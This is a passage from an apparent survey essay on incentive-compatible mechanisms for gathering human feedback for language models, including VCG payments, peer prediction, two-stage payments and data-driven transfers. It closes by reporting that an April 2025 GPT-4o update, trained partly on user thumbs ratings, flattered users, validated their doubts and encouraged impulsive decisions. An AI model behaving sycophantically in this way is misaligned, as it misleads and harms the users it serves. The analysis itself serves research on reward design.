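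If each voter's information is a signal of either −1 or +1, nobody can exaggerate, and a voting rule can select the Condorcet winner even under the ex post requirement. One such rule holds repeated votes between the two most extreme remaining options and publishes each count so that voters can learn from it. The restriction applies to what voters know as well as what they may say, so a developer doesn't meet it by collecting only thumbs up or down from raters with more detailed knowledge.

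For richer signals, Gershkov and colleagues propose a weaker target, the option that would win every two-way vote among people who know only their own signals. The developer can reach it by asking each voter for their favourite option and choosing the median. In equilibrium, each voter works out what the others probably know if that voter's report is the median, and reports accordingly. With signals spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the weights above, a voter with signal s reports 0.8s. The method doesn't use all the information in the signals. If they are −0.1, 0 and 1, the middle voter would favour 0.18 after hearing them all, but the median report is 0. Each voter also reports only one number, so the method doesn't address the nurse, whose attitude to risk is separate from what she has seen.

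### Charging for influence

Payments escape the voting bound when values are private. Sun and colleagues developed their VCG payment for a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, and divides the cost among them. Each group i reports its reward model and its number of members, w_i. The company then picks the model π that maximises

Σ_i w_i · v_i(π) − D(π),

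where v_i(π) is the average score that group i's reward model gives to π's answers, and D is the penalty for drift.

Without payments, a group that understates the value of its least favourite answer gets a model that gives that answer less often and the group's preferred answers more often. The other groups bear the loss, so the group that misreports has no reason to accept the compromise that honest reports would produce.

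Let W₋ᵢ(π) be the total above without group i's value but with the whole drift penalty. Group i pays

(the highest possible W₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(the chosen π).

Honest reporting is then best for every group, as with any VCG payment under private values. Sun and colleagues also prove that, with the usual drift penalties, any other payment that always makes honesty best for a group differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's report.

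Their simulations included three groups that valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. The table shows what happened when the helpfulness group lied and the others reported honestly.

| Group sizes | First group's report | Its value from the model | Its value after payment | Total value for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Honest | 2.66 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Claims 1.5 times its true size | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
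| 4, 5, 3 | Honest | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Claims 3 times its true size | 4.00 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

In the second case, lying almost quadrupled what the first group got from the model and reduced the groups' combined total by more than 40%. With the payment, the first group lost by lying. However, the "groups" were reward models with invented sizes, the researchers tried only simple lies, and the company chose from a limited menu of blended models. The results confirm that the payment works as calculated, but they can't show whether real clients would understand or respond to it.

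The payment also takes a lot of computation, because finding the highest possible W₋ᵢ means training another model without group i, so ten groups would need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest either using versions of the model saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but can make some payments negative. Small errors in measuring a group's reward model add little incentive to lie. If no score is off by more than ε, group i can gain at most 2w_i · ε by lying.

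Interdependent values are a more serious problem. Suppose three hospitals of equal size must choose between full answers and warnings. Warnings are worth 0 to each hospital. Hospital 1 values full answers at −4, and the other two value them at 3 each. If hospital 1 simply dislikes full answers, then full answers have a total value of 2 and are the efficient choice. But hospital 1 may have found a dangerous interaction, and if the others knew about it, they would value full answers at −4 too. The true total is then −12, but Sun and colleagues' rule still adds the reported values of −4, 3 and 3 and chooses full answers.

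The company could let hospital 1 report the danger, then revise the other hospitals' values to match the report. If it calculates the payment from the revised values, hospital 1 pays nothing for warnings, because the others seem to want them too. A hospital that merely dislikes full answers would then invent a danger. If the company uses the original values, hospital 1 pays 6 for warnings that are worth only 4 to it, so a hospital with real evidence would keep quiet. No payment between 0 and 6 would lead only the hospital with real evidence to report a danger, because both types of hospital would pay up to 4 for warnings.

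### Paying raters according to other raters

Other schemes pay for information by comparing each rater's report with what other people say. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced one of these, called peer prediction, in 2005. The developer uses one rater's report to forecast another's, then pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is.

For example, suppose a stated dose is equally likely to be right or wrong, and each rater's private check is correct 80% of the time. A rater who finds the dose wrong should expect another rater's check to agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The developer knows this, so when a rater reports "wrong", the developer forecasts a 68% chance that the other rater will also report "wrong". The developer can score the forecast as 1 minus the square of its error. An honest rater then expects a score of about 0.78, compared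 with 0.65 for a rater who reports the opposite of what they found.

Honesty is an equilibrium here, but not the only one. If all the raters say "right" without checking, each gets a score of about 0.90, so they earn more than they would by checking and answering honestly.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know such probabilities. Raters give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. They earn more for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. If 30% of raters call a joke offensive and the typical prediction was 20%, those raters earn ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, for their answer. The other 70% get ln(0.7/0.8), a loss of about 0.13. The reasoning is that holding a view is evidence that the view is common, so people who hold it should expect others to underestimate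 how common it is, and should expect a sincere answer to earn more than an insincere one. Prelec's method can be used for opinions with no correct answer, but it assumes a large group whose members share the same background beliefs.

Both methods assume that raters care only about the payment. If a rater also cares about the model, the payment has to outweigh that interest. In the dose example, an honest report earns about 0.13 points more than a lie on average, so deterring a rater who would gain $1 from lying takes about $8 per point. A developer can afford that for ordinary raters in a large group, where one report has little effect. For an advertiser that would gain $1,000, the developer would have to pay about $7,700 per point, and the advertiser's pay would vary by about $2,800 depending on whether one other rater agreed.

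These methods are related to the side bets that exploit correlated types, and they likewise cannot check evidence that only one rater holds, such as the pharmacist's knowledge of a rare interaction. They work better when raters have seen different cases of the same common mistake, because their reports can be checked against one another. But if raters are asked only which answer is better, a truthful reply still mixes taste with evidence.

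### Paying with influence

A developer can also reward accuracy with influence instead of money. Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed such a scheme in 2024. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, raters give feedback repeatedly and the developer combines it in a weighted average. The developer tries to identify the most accurate rater over time, and adjusts the weights so that raters do best by giving honest feedback. Cai and Li's later method also uses raters' records, but to detect careless raters rather than strategic ones.

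Suppose two raters start with equal weight and one overstates a danger by one unit. The average rises by half a unit. If a later check exposes the error and the developer cuts that rater's weight to 0.1, the same exaggeration would move the next average by a tenth of a unit. This gives a rater who cares about many future decisions a reason to be honest now, without any payment from the developer.

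This incentive is weakest when raters have the most reason to misreport. A rater can build up weight by being accurate on questions of no personal interest, then use it on the one question they care about. A rater who plans to leave has no future influence to lose. Kleine Buening and colleagues also point out that Hao and Duan assume that raters want to move the estimated reward, while real raters care about how the final model behaves. A small change in the reward can change the model's behavior a lot or not at all.

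Weighting raters by accuracy also requires a standard to measure accuracy against. The developer can look up whether a stated dose is correct, but tone has no correct answer, so the "most accurate" rater would be the one whose tastes are closest to the chosen standard. If that standard is the majority's view, raters with unusual tastes lose influence for reporting them honestly. On factual questions, a pharmacist who knows of a rare drug interaction that most raters don't know about also loses influence, at least until patients are harmed and the developer finds out.

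## Payments settled after the outcome is seen

If a developer will eventually learn whether the pharmacist was right, it can choose the model's behaviour when the warning arrives and settle payments later. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that this delay is enough to make efficiency possible. The earlier impossibility results had implicitly assumed that people cannot observe what the outcome was worth to them before the final payments are made.

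### Reporting twice

In Mezzetti's mechanism, agents first report their types, and the designer chooses the outcome that is efficient if those reports are true. The agents then experience the outcome and learn what it was worth to them. Each reports this realised payoff, and only then does the designer settle the transfers. Agent i receives

Σ_{j≠i} (the payoff agent j reports) − h_i,

where h_i is an amount that agent i cannot influence, such as one that depends only on the other agents' first reports. If the others are honest both times, agent i ends up with everybody's payoffs added together, minus a constant. Agent i therefore wants the efficient outcome, and an honest first report is the way to get it.

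In the oil drilling example, driller 1 has found either 10 units with a cost of 5 or 12 units with a cost of 7, so winning is worth 5 + q₂ to it in both cases, where q₂ is the oil in the other half of the tract. Driller 2's cost is 6. If driller 2 wins, its profit is 4 + q₂ in the first case and 6 + q₂ in the second, and driller 1 now receives a transfer that increases with that profit. Driller 1 therefore prefers to win in the first case and lose in the second, which is the efficient outcome in both cases.

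Only one step of the theorem's proof fails here. The proof includes the expected transfer in a term, c(t), that depends on the agent's report but not on the agent's true type. With payments settled after the outcome, the transfer includes the others' actual payoffs, which depend on the agent's true signals. A signal s(k) therefore affects its owner with the total weight T(k) instead of the private weight a(k), and the equality of cross-derivatives becomes the one that efficient probabilities always satisfy. Jehiel and Moldovanu derived that equality by imagining agents who cared about the total value of the outcome, and Mezzetti's transfers give real agents the same motive.

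The revelation principle doesn't rule this out. The second report is also a message, but agents send it after learning something new. Agents can learn about each other from their own payoffs when values are interdependent, but not when they are private. For example, a driller who finds less oil than expected has learned something about the rival's test.

In slides on trade between a buyer and a seller, Kunimoto and Zhang (2019) state that a generalised version of the mechanism guarantees that honesty in both rounds is an equilibrium, the outcome is efficient, and the transfers sum to zero.

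### Trouble with the second report

An agent's second report affects only what other agents receive. Driller 2 gets the same payoff whether it reports its profit correctly or makes up a number, so the mechanism relies on agents telling the truth when they are indifferent. Two agents can also easily exploit it together. If driller 2 overstates its profit by a million, driller 1 receives an extra million from the designer, and driller 1 can do the same for driller 2.

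*A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* changes the payments so that an honest second report is strictly best, but the new equilibrium is no longer subgame perfect, because it relies on behaviour that would not be in people's interest if somebody had already lied. To illustrate with a simple fine, suppose the designer calculates from the first reports what each agent's payoff should be, and fines anyone whose second report differs. If everyone was honest in the first round, honesty in the second avoids the fine. But if driller 1 has overstated its oil, driller 2's profit will be lower than calculated. Driller 2 would then be fined for telling the truth, and would do better to report the calculated profit, which conceals driller 1's lie.

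How much driller 2 can see also matters. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations (2015)* considers two-stage mechanisms in which agents don't see each other's types before making their second report. It distinguishes the equilibrium there from the equilibrium under full observation, which Mezzetti used.

Bergemann and colleagues also object that agents may perceive their own payoffs only with noise. A driller can read its profit from its accounts, but a rater who has used a slightly more cautious model for six months would struggle to quantify the difference. Some raters don't notice when an experimenter replaces the answer they just chose with another.

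Two-stage payments also don't guarantee that people will want to take part. Jehiel and Moldovanu allow the designer to compel participation, so Mezzetti's mechanism answers their theorem under the same condition, but a buyer and seller can refuse to trade. In earlier work, Kunimoto and Zhang found that the generalised mechanism produces efficient, voluntary trade when only one of the two has private information. When both have private information, it never does so in their example, though a harsher "shoot-the-liar" mechanism sometimes does.

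Kunimoto and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient bilateral trade with interdependent values*, develop an approximate version of the harsher mechanism. They identify a condition, based on how each party's information affects the other's valuation, under which voluntary trade can come close to full efficiency. They also characterise when two-stage mechanisms can make it exactly efficient. The parties in their model learn about the state only partially, through their own payoffs. This limits what they can learn, since a buyer who decides against a used car never finds out how well it would have run.

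A developer is in an easier position than a buyer and seller who must settle payments between themselves without outside money, because it can subsidise the people it consults. It would still need to make taking part worthwhile for them.

### Using data instead of a second report

The data-driven VCG mechanism of Bergemann and colleagues also delays the transfers. The designer estimates the state from data that arrive after the outcome and calculates the others' payoffs from that estimate, so no one has to report how the outcome turned out.

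The order of events is as follows. Each rater learns a preference type θ_i and a signal s_i, and reports both. The developer chooses the outcome x* that maximises the expected sum of the raters' utilities, given all the reports. People use the model, and the developer obtains an estimate ω̂ of the state. Rater i then receives

t_i = Σ_{j≠i} u_j(x*, ω̂, θ_j) − h_i,

where θ_j is the preference type that rater j reported and h_i is again an amount that rater i cannot influence. A negative t_i is a charge. If the state doesn't affect anyone's utility, this is the ordinary VCG mechanism.

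To prove that honesty is best, suppose that the developer observes ω exactly and the other raters are honest. Suppose also that rater i has somehow learned everyone's types. Any report that leads to an outcome x gives rater i an expected payoff of

E[u_i(x, ω, θ_i) + Σ_{j≠i} u_j(x, ω, θ_j) | s₁, …, s_n] − h_i.

The first part is the total value of x, given everything the raters jointly know. If a rater reports honestly, the developer chooses the x that maximises this total, so the rater cannot gain by lying. This argument does not depend on the number of dimensions in a type, and it holds for every combination of types, so honesty is a posterior equilibrium.

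This mechanism requires the other raters to be honest, unlike the VCG mechanism under private values. If rater 2 overstates a danger by one unit, rater 1 will want to understate it by one unit to bring the model back to where it should be.

### The two raters once more

In the earlier example, rater i's utility was −(x − θ_i − ω)² and rater 2 had θ = s = 0. Rater 1 favoured x = 2 both as type (2, 0), when they liked caution, and as type (0, 2), when they knew of a danger, so payments based only on reports couldn't separate the two types.

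The later data will show ω = 0 for type (2, 0) and ω = 2 for type (0, 2). Set h₁ to zero for now, so that rater 1 simply pays rater 2's loss. When ω is 0, rater 1's own loss and the charge add up to

(x − 2)² + x²,

which is smallest at x = 1. When ω is 2, they add up to (x − 2)² + (x − 2)², which is smallest at x = 2. These are the efficient outcomes. Each type would lose 2 by posing as the other.

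The same payments resolve the contradiction among the four types for whom no fixed difference in payment between x = 1.5 and x = 2 could work.

| Type (θ, s) | ω | Rater 1's own gain from x = 2 over x = 1.5 | Extra charge for x = 2 | Better for rater 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2 |

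The extra charge now varies with the state, and every type prefers its efficient outcome.

### Paid for information, charged for bias

Bergemann and colleagues use an example to show that these transfers reward agents for information and charge them for bias. The choice of h_i makes the two parts visible. Let h₁ be the utility that rater 2 would have had, in the state that actually occurred, if the developer had consulted only rater 2. Rater 1 cannot influence this amount, because a report doesn't change the danger itself. Without rater 1's report, the developer would have used its prior guess about s₁, which we can call μ. Rater 1's transfer is then

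(s₁ − μ)² − (θ₁ − θ₂)²/4.

The first term is how much rater 2 gains from rater 1's evidence, which is larger when the evidence is more surprising. The second is how much rater 2 loses because the developer also took rater 1's taste into account. Suppose s₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, so μ is 1. Type (2, 0) earns 1 for the evidence that there is no danger and pays 1 for an unusual taste, for a net payment of 0. Type (0, 2) earns 1 and pays nothing.

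When payments depended only on reports, the price of evidence had to be d = θ₁ − θ₂, which the developer couldn't know. When payments are settled after the outcome is seen, true evidence costs rater 1 nothing, because the danger moves rater 2's favourite outcome by the same amount as it moves the model. Only a false report moves the model away from what rater 2 wants. If rater 1 overstates the danger by e, rater 1's loss falls by d · e − e², but the charge rises by d · e + e², so rater 1 is worse off by 2e² whatever d is.

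The same payment works for the three hospitals, where no fixed charge could distinguish a hospital with evidence of a dangerous interaction from one that merely disliked full answers. Hospital 1 valued full answers at −4. Each of the other two valued them at 3 if there was no danger and at −4 if there was. Suppose a clinical study will later show whether the interaction exists.

If the study finds an interaction, hospital 1's report has saved the others a combined loss of 8, and the developer pays hospital 1 that amount. If the study finds no interaction, the others have lost a combined value of 6 because of the report, and hospital 1 pays 6. A hospital that merely dislikes full answers would gain 4 from getting warnings instead but pay 6, so it would lose 2 by inventing the danger.

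These payments can be very small or very large. In the earlier example with 1,000 raters who had similar evidence, one more signal reduces the others' expected losses by about 0.001 in total, so a rater earns about 0.001 for it on average. A pharmacist who alone knows about a part of ω with a variance of 1 would earn about 999 on average. The developer could recover some of this by charging a fixed fee to take part, but the pharmacist might then decline if free to do so.

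### When the developer has only an estimate

The proof assumed that the developer observes the state itself. Bergemann and colleagues also give guarantees for two kinds of estimate.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average, however noisy it is. If each rater's utility is affine in the state, meaning that it has the form

u_j(x, ω, θ_j) = A_j(x, θ_j) + B_j(x, θ_j) · ω,

then the average transfer based on the estimate equals the transfer based on the true state. Honesty remains exactly optimal for raters who care only about their average payoff.

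For instance, suppose a full answer is worth 5 − 40ω to rater 2, where ω is the share of users who misread dosing advice. If ω is 0.1, the answer is worth 1. Observing one user chosen at random gives an unbiased estimate of this value. There is a 90% chance that the user reads the advice correctly, which implies a value of 5, and a 10% chance that the user misreads it, which implies −35, so the average is 1. Risk-averse raters would object to payments that vary this much. With 100 users, the average is the same but the standard deviation falls from 12 to 1.2.

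The quadratic utility in the two-rater example, −(x − θ)² + 2(x − θ)ω − ω², isn't affine in ω, but it is close enough because the only nonlinear term, −ω², doesn't contain x. Noise in the estimate of ω therefore adds its variance to rater 2's calculated loss, which does no harm if the variance is the same whatever the model does.

If one behaviour produces more precise data than another, rater 1 has a new reason to lie. Type (2, 0) loses 2 by posing as type (0, 2), so it would gain from lying if the variance were more than 2 lower at x = 2 than at x = 1. A developer that knows these variances can correct the transfers for them.

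A consistent estimate gets closer to the truth as data accumulate, but it may be biased for any finite amount of data. With such an estimate, honesty is approximately optimal. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the most a rater can gain by lying goes to zero at roughly the rate the estimate converges.

A simple bound explains why. Suppose that a change of one unit in ω changes any rater's utility by at most L. Errors in the estimate can then make the transfer for one outcome too high, and the transfer for another too low, by at most L(n − 1) times the average size of the error. So a lie gains at most

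2L(n − 1) · E|ω̂ − ω|.

If the estimate is an average of independent observations, four times as many observations will halve this bound. When there are many raters, one report usually changes the outcome very little, so the errors in the two transfers nearly cancel, even though the factor n − 1 in the bound is large.

The actual gain can be much smaller than the bound. In the two-rater example, suppose the estimate is 0.1 too high on average at every outcome. Rater 1 then does best by overstating the danger by 0.05, and gains only 0.005.

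| What the developer learns | Condition on utility | Result when the others are honest |
|---|---|---|
| The state itself | Depends on the outcome, the state and one's own preference type | Honesty is exactly optimal |
| An unbiased estimate | Also affine in the state | Honesty is exactly optimal |
| A consistent estimate | Also changes smoothly with the state | The gain from lying shrinks at about the estimate's rate |

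All three results take the estimate's statistical properties as given. Whether records of what users do have those properties is a separate matter.

### A version for generated text

Bergemann and colleagues adapt the mechanism to a language model that writes text on behalf of several agents. In an earlier proposal, *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising (2024)*, advertisers reported how much they valued each possible reply to a user's query. An auctioneer then balanced those values against closeness to a reference model, to keep the reply useful to the user. Each advertiser's reward depended only on the query and the reply, so values were private and honest reporting was always the best strategy.

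The data-driven version also lets agents have evidence about a shared state, such as how users will react to a product claim. Let V(y) be the expected total value of an answer y to all the agents, given all their signals. For each prompt, the designer chooses the distribution π that maximises

Σ_y π(y) · V(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference model. The solution is the same as in RLHF, with V(y) in place of the fitted reward.

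The only change to the transfers is that each agent must receive the others' values, calculated from the later data, minus the penalty for drift from the reference model. The penalty is treated like a loss to another agent. Each agent's net payoff then equals the total value to all agents minus the penalty, up to a constant, so the proof still holds.

To see why the penalty matters, suppose there are two clients and two answers, a full answer and a warning. The reference model gives each answer half the time, and β is 1. The warning is worth 2 more than the full answer to client 1, either because client 1 likes warnings or because it knows of a danger. To client 2, the two answers are worth the same if there is no danger, and the warning is worth 2 more if there is. The efficient model gives the warning 88% of the time when client 1 merely likes warnings, and 98% when the danger is real.

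If client 1 only likes warnings but claims to know of a danger, it gains 0.20 from the extra warnings. Client 2's value doesn't change, because there is no danger. The drift penalty rises by about 0.28, so client 1 loses by lying if the transfer includes the penalty and gains otherwise. If the danger is real and client 1 conceals it, each client loses 0.20 and the penalty falls by 0.28, which leaves client 1 about 0.13 worse off.

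The designer can base these payments on one sampled answer y instead of averaging over every possible text. It uses the others' values for y and replaces the penalty with ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), and both are correct on average.

Bergemann and colleagues compare this objective with RLHF's. Unlike the single reward function in RLHF, V is a sum of separate values that the designer revises using the agents' pooled evidence.

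Adding raters in the same proportions also widens the gap between answers in a sum of values, but not in the fitted reward. The fitted gap is 0.85 whether 70 out of 100 raters favour an answer or 7,000 out of 10,000 do. In a sum of values, a hundred times as many people makes the gap a hundred times as large, so the developer would have to increase β a hundredfold to keep the same balance between the agents and the reference model.

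The scheme also requires the designer to keep track of each agent and bill them weeks after the model has answered. A company that sells space in a chatbot's replies already has accounts with its advertisers, but a developer would find it much harder to charge contractors after their work has ended.

### Preferences that depend on other people's preferences

The guarantees require that other people's private information affect a rater only through the state. Bergemann and colleagues show that the mechanism can fail when a rater's payoff depends directly on someone else's preference type. Data about ω don't reveal whether rater 1 reported θ₁ truthfully, so if rater 2 cares about θ₁, rater 1 can lie to change how rater 2's payoff is calculated.

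Suppose rater 2 has no taste for caution but is considerate, so rater 2's favourite outcome moves halfway towards rater 1's. Let ω be 0 and θ₁ be 2, so rater 1's favourite outcome is 2 and rater 2's is 1. The efficient outcome is 1.5, where each rater loses 0.25. If rater 1 reports θ₁ truthfully, the developer charges rater 1 rater 2's loss of 0.25, which brings rater 1's loss and charge to 0.50. If rater 1 instead reports a θ₁ of 2.4, the developer concludes that the favourites are 2.4 and 1.2, and chooses 1.8. It calculates rater 2's loss as 0.6², or 0.36, and charges rater 1 that amount. Rater 1's own loss is 0.04, so rater 1's loss and charge fall to 0.40. But rater 2's true loss is 0.64, so the raters' combined loss rises from 0.50 to 0.68.

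Mezzetti's mechanism would catch this lie, because rater 2 would report the actual loss of 0.64. Asking people how things turned out can therefore reveal what data about the state cannot, if they know the answer and bother to give it.

In this example, a different payment would also restore honesty, because rater 1 can misreport only one number once ω is public. Such a payment generally won't work when tastes have several dimensions. The signals in Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem can be tastes as well as facts, so the impossibility still applies to any part of them that the later data don't reveal.

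Many people care about what others want from a model. Someone may accept a blunter style after learning that most users prefer it, or object less to a behaviour once they know nobody else minds it. Concern for strangers' safety depends instead on how often strangers are harmed, which is a fact about ω.

### The cost of finding things out

Bergemann and colleagues take the agents' signals as given, so their model omits the effort of acquiring them. A rater who has to search records or test a program must do that work before making any report, so a mechanism that makes honesty optimal could still leave raters with little information to report.

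In simple cases, the payments encourage the right amount of effort. Suppose the two raters have the same tastes, and rater 1 could find out at some cost whether s₁ is 0 or 2. If rater 1 doesn't look, the developer assumes 1 and each rater loses 1. If rater 1 looks and reports honestly, neither loses anything, and rater 1 also earns 1 for the information. Rater 1 therefore gains 2 by looking, which equals the total loss the two raters avoid, and will look whenever looking costs less than 2.

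A rater who reports 0 or 2 at random earns 1 when the guess is right and pays 3 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 1 even before counting the harm from a badly chosen model. The rater would do better to admit ignorance and receive nothing. But the developer must allow that answer and know how accurate a signal is once a rater has looked.

Effort is harder to coordinate when the value of one rater's evidence depends on what the others do. If two records reveal a danger only in combination, neither rater has a reason to search unless they expect the other to search too. When evidence overlaps, too many raters may check. If 1,000 similar raters all check the same danger, the last check is worth about 0.001 to the whole group. If the effort of checking outweighs that value, some of them should not check, but each must decide before knowing how many others will.

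## Whether user behaviour is good enough evidence

Bergemann and colleagues propose using later data to set what each rater receives or pays. Developers also collect a lot of data after release, but they mostly use it to train the next model. Retraining alone gives raters no reason to be truthful. Suppose rater 1, who simply prefers a cautious model, falsely claims to know of a danger, and the model becomes one unit too cautious. Six months later, the data show that there is no danger, and the developer retrains the model. Rater 1 has had the model they wanted for six months and paid nothing for it. To deter the lie, the developer would have to charge rater 1 for it or give less weight to rater 1's later reports.

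### What developers do with user data

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on its users' behaviour many times a day. Its Tab feature suggests what a programmer will type next. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

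0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

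Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a test on users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Meta has used a simpler signal, the heart emoji. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart to an answer. They then trained a language model on this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Users add hearts to only about 0.1% of messages,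 so this was a rise from roughly 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million messages.

None of these developers describes using the data to pay or charge anyone for a report. Some of the data also resemble reports more than others. A heart is a message that a user chooses to send, and a group that wanted to change the model could send hearts insincerely. A programmer usually keeps an edit because the code is useful, and would have to put up with bad code to send a false signal.

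If the later data come from people whose payments depend on them, the developer also has to guard against false data. Bergemann and colleagues suggest calculating each participant's payment only from data that the others supply. An advertiser would then gain nothing for itself by inventing customer complaints, but it would also have no reason to collect the data carefully.

### When the data are biased

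The guarantees for data-driven payments assume that the estimate of the state is correct on average, or becomes correct as data accumulate. But behavioural data can be wrong in the same direction no matter how many users there are. For example, people who misread dosing advice and never notice won't complain about it, so complaints will understate the danger.

The quadratic example, now with n raters, shows what such an error does to raters' incentives. Suppose the developer's estimate of ω is too high by b, however cautious the model is. Rater i's own loss still depends on the true danger, but the charge for the others' losses depends on the estimate. If the others report honestly, rater i wants the level of caution, x, that minimises

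(x − θ_i − ω)² + Σ_{j≠i} (x − θ_j − ω − b)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

n · x = Σ_j θ_j + n · ω + (n − 1) · b.

The efficient x is the average of the θs plus ω, so rater i wants to move the model away from it by

b(n − 1)/n.

The other raters' miscalculated losses account for half the bias with two raters and almost all of it with 1,000, because the losses of the other 999 then far outweigh rater i's own.

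The gain from this move is b²(n − 1)²/n. If b is 0.1, the gain is 0.005 with two raters but about 10 with 1,000. A limit on reports could prevent a single rater among 1,000 from moving the model that far, because the rater would have to overstate the evidence by about 100 units. But overstating it by one unit would still gain the rater about 0.2, compared with 0.002 for the same exaggeration in the earlier example without later data.

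All the raters also want the model to behave the same way. If each of the 1,000 overstates the evidence by a tenth of a unit, the model becomes about 0.1 too cautious, and no rater can gain by reporting honestly instead. Each rater then loses only 0.01 from the model's behaviour. If b were 1, each would lose about 1, as much as if the developer had ignored every report.

A developer that knows the bias b can subtract it. The developer could estimate b by checking a sample of cases against a trusted source, such as medical records. Collecting more complaints would not help, because the average of a million is as biased as the average of a thousand.

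### Effects of the option not chosen

After the release, a developer sees what the chosen model does but not what another model would have done. Bergemann and colleagues show how this can defeat a payment rule that websites commonly use to sell advertising. Two bidders compete for one advertising slot, and the winner pays for each click on its ad. The price per click is what a click is worth to the other bidder. These numbers fit their example:

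| | Value per click | Clicks per showing | Value per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bidder 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bidder 2 should win. But suppose bidder 1 claims that its ad gets 0.3 clicks per showing. Its ad appears to be worth 0.6, so it wins and pays 1 per click. It earns 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1 per showing, whereas it would have earned nothing by reporting honestly. The total value falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

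The website will soon detect that bidder 1's ad gets few clicks, but the right price also depends on how many clicks bidder 2's ad would have received. Bidder 2 loses 0.5 in value each time bidder 1's ad is shown, so the right price is 5 per click, not 1. If both ads were certain to have the same click rate, clicks on one would show the click rate of the other, and the usual price would work.

In this example the website could do without later data, because each bidder has information only about its own ad. It could rely on bidder 2's report and charge bidder 1 a flat 0.5 per showing. Later data matter when bidders also know something about each other's click rates, because bidder 1 can then gain by understating the click rate of bidder 2's ad.

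Randomisation can supply the missing data. With probability p, the website shows the ad that seems best, and otherwise it picks one of the two at random. The bidder with the seemingly better ad pays whenever someone clicks on the other ad. Bergemann and colleagues set this payment at

2θ/(1 − p),

where θ is the other bidder's value per click. If bidder 1 lies its way into first place and p is 0.9, bidder 2's ad still appears 5% of the time. Bidder 1 pays 20 for each click on it, which averages 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 per showing. The lie gains it only 0.18, because it makes bidder 1's ad appear 95% of the time instead of 5%. (Multiplying the payment by p would match it exactly to this change in how often the ad appears.)

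The remedy shows the wrong ad 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.015 per showing. Raising p to 0.99 reduces the loss to 0.0015 but raises the payment to 200 per click. The average payment is still 0.5, but its standard deviation grows from about 3 to about 10. As p approaches 1, the payment per click grows without limit, so risk-averse bidders would object long before the loss disappeared.

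The website can avoid needing the missing data by paying bidder 1, whenever bidder 2 wins, the value of the clicks on bidder 2's ad, which averages 0.5 per showing. Bidder 1 then gets 0.5 by being honest and 0.2 by lying. This is a data-driven VCG mechanism with h_i set to zero, and it requires data only about the ad that people saw. But the website has to pay a bidder for losing. It could recover the money by charging bidder 1 a fee based on bidder 2's report, though bidder 1 might refuse to take part if it expected bidder 2's ad to do worse than reported.

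Developers of language models can randomise by running an A/B test, in which they give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Meta, Cursor and OpenAI run such tests. In the medicines case, a developer whose released model declines to give doses learns nothing about how people would misread full answers. It could find out by giving full answers to 5% of users, but those users would get the answers that the developer believes are more dangerous.

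Selection also affects whose reactions the developer sees. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often add them when saying goodbye. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from friendly conversations. Users also tend not to reward refusals, even appropriate ones. Han and colleagues tried to filter out examples that penalised safe behaviour, but this made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward.

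### When the model changes the evidence

A model can also affect the behaviour that the developer uses to judge it. In an earlier example, a full answer was worth 5 − 40ω to rater 2, where ω is the share of users who misread dosing advice. If ω is 0.1, the answer is worth 1. Suppose a warning is worth 2 to rater 2, and rater 1 prefers the full answer by 0.5, so the warning is efficient. But suppose also that full answers are so reassuring that half the users who misread them never realise it. The developer will then estimate from the data that ω is 0.05 and that a full answer is worth 3 to rater 2. Rater 1 can now gain 1.5 by hiding evidence of the danger, 0.5 from the full answer itself and 1 from a higher transfer. Data from more users would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

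OpenAI ran into this problem in ordinary training, without any payments. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

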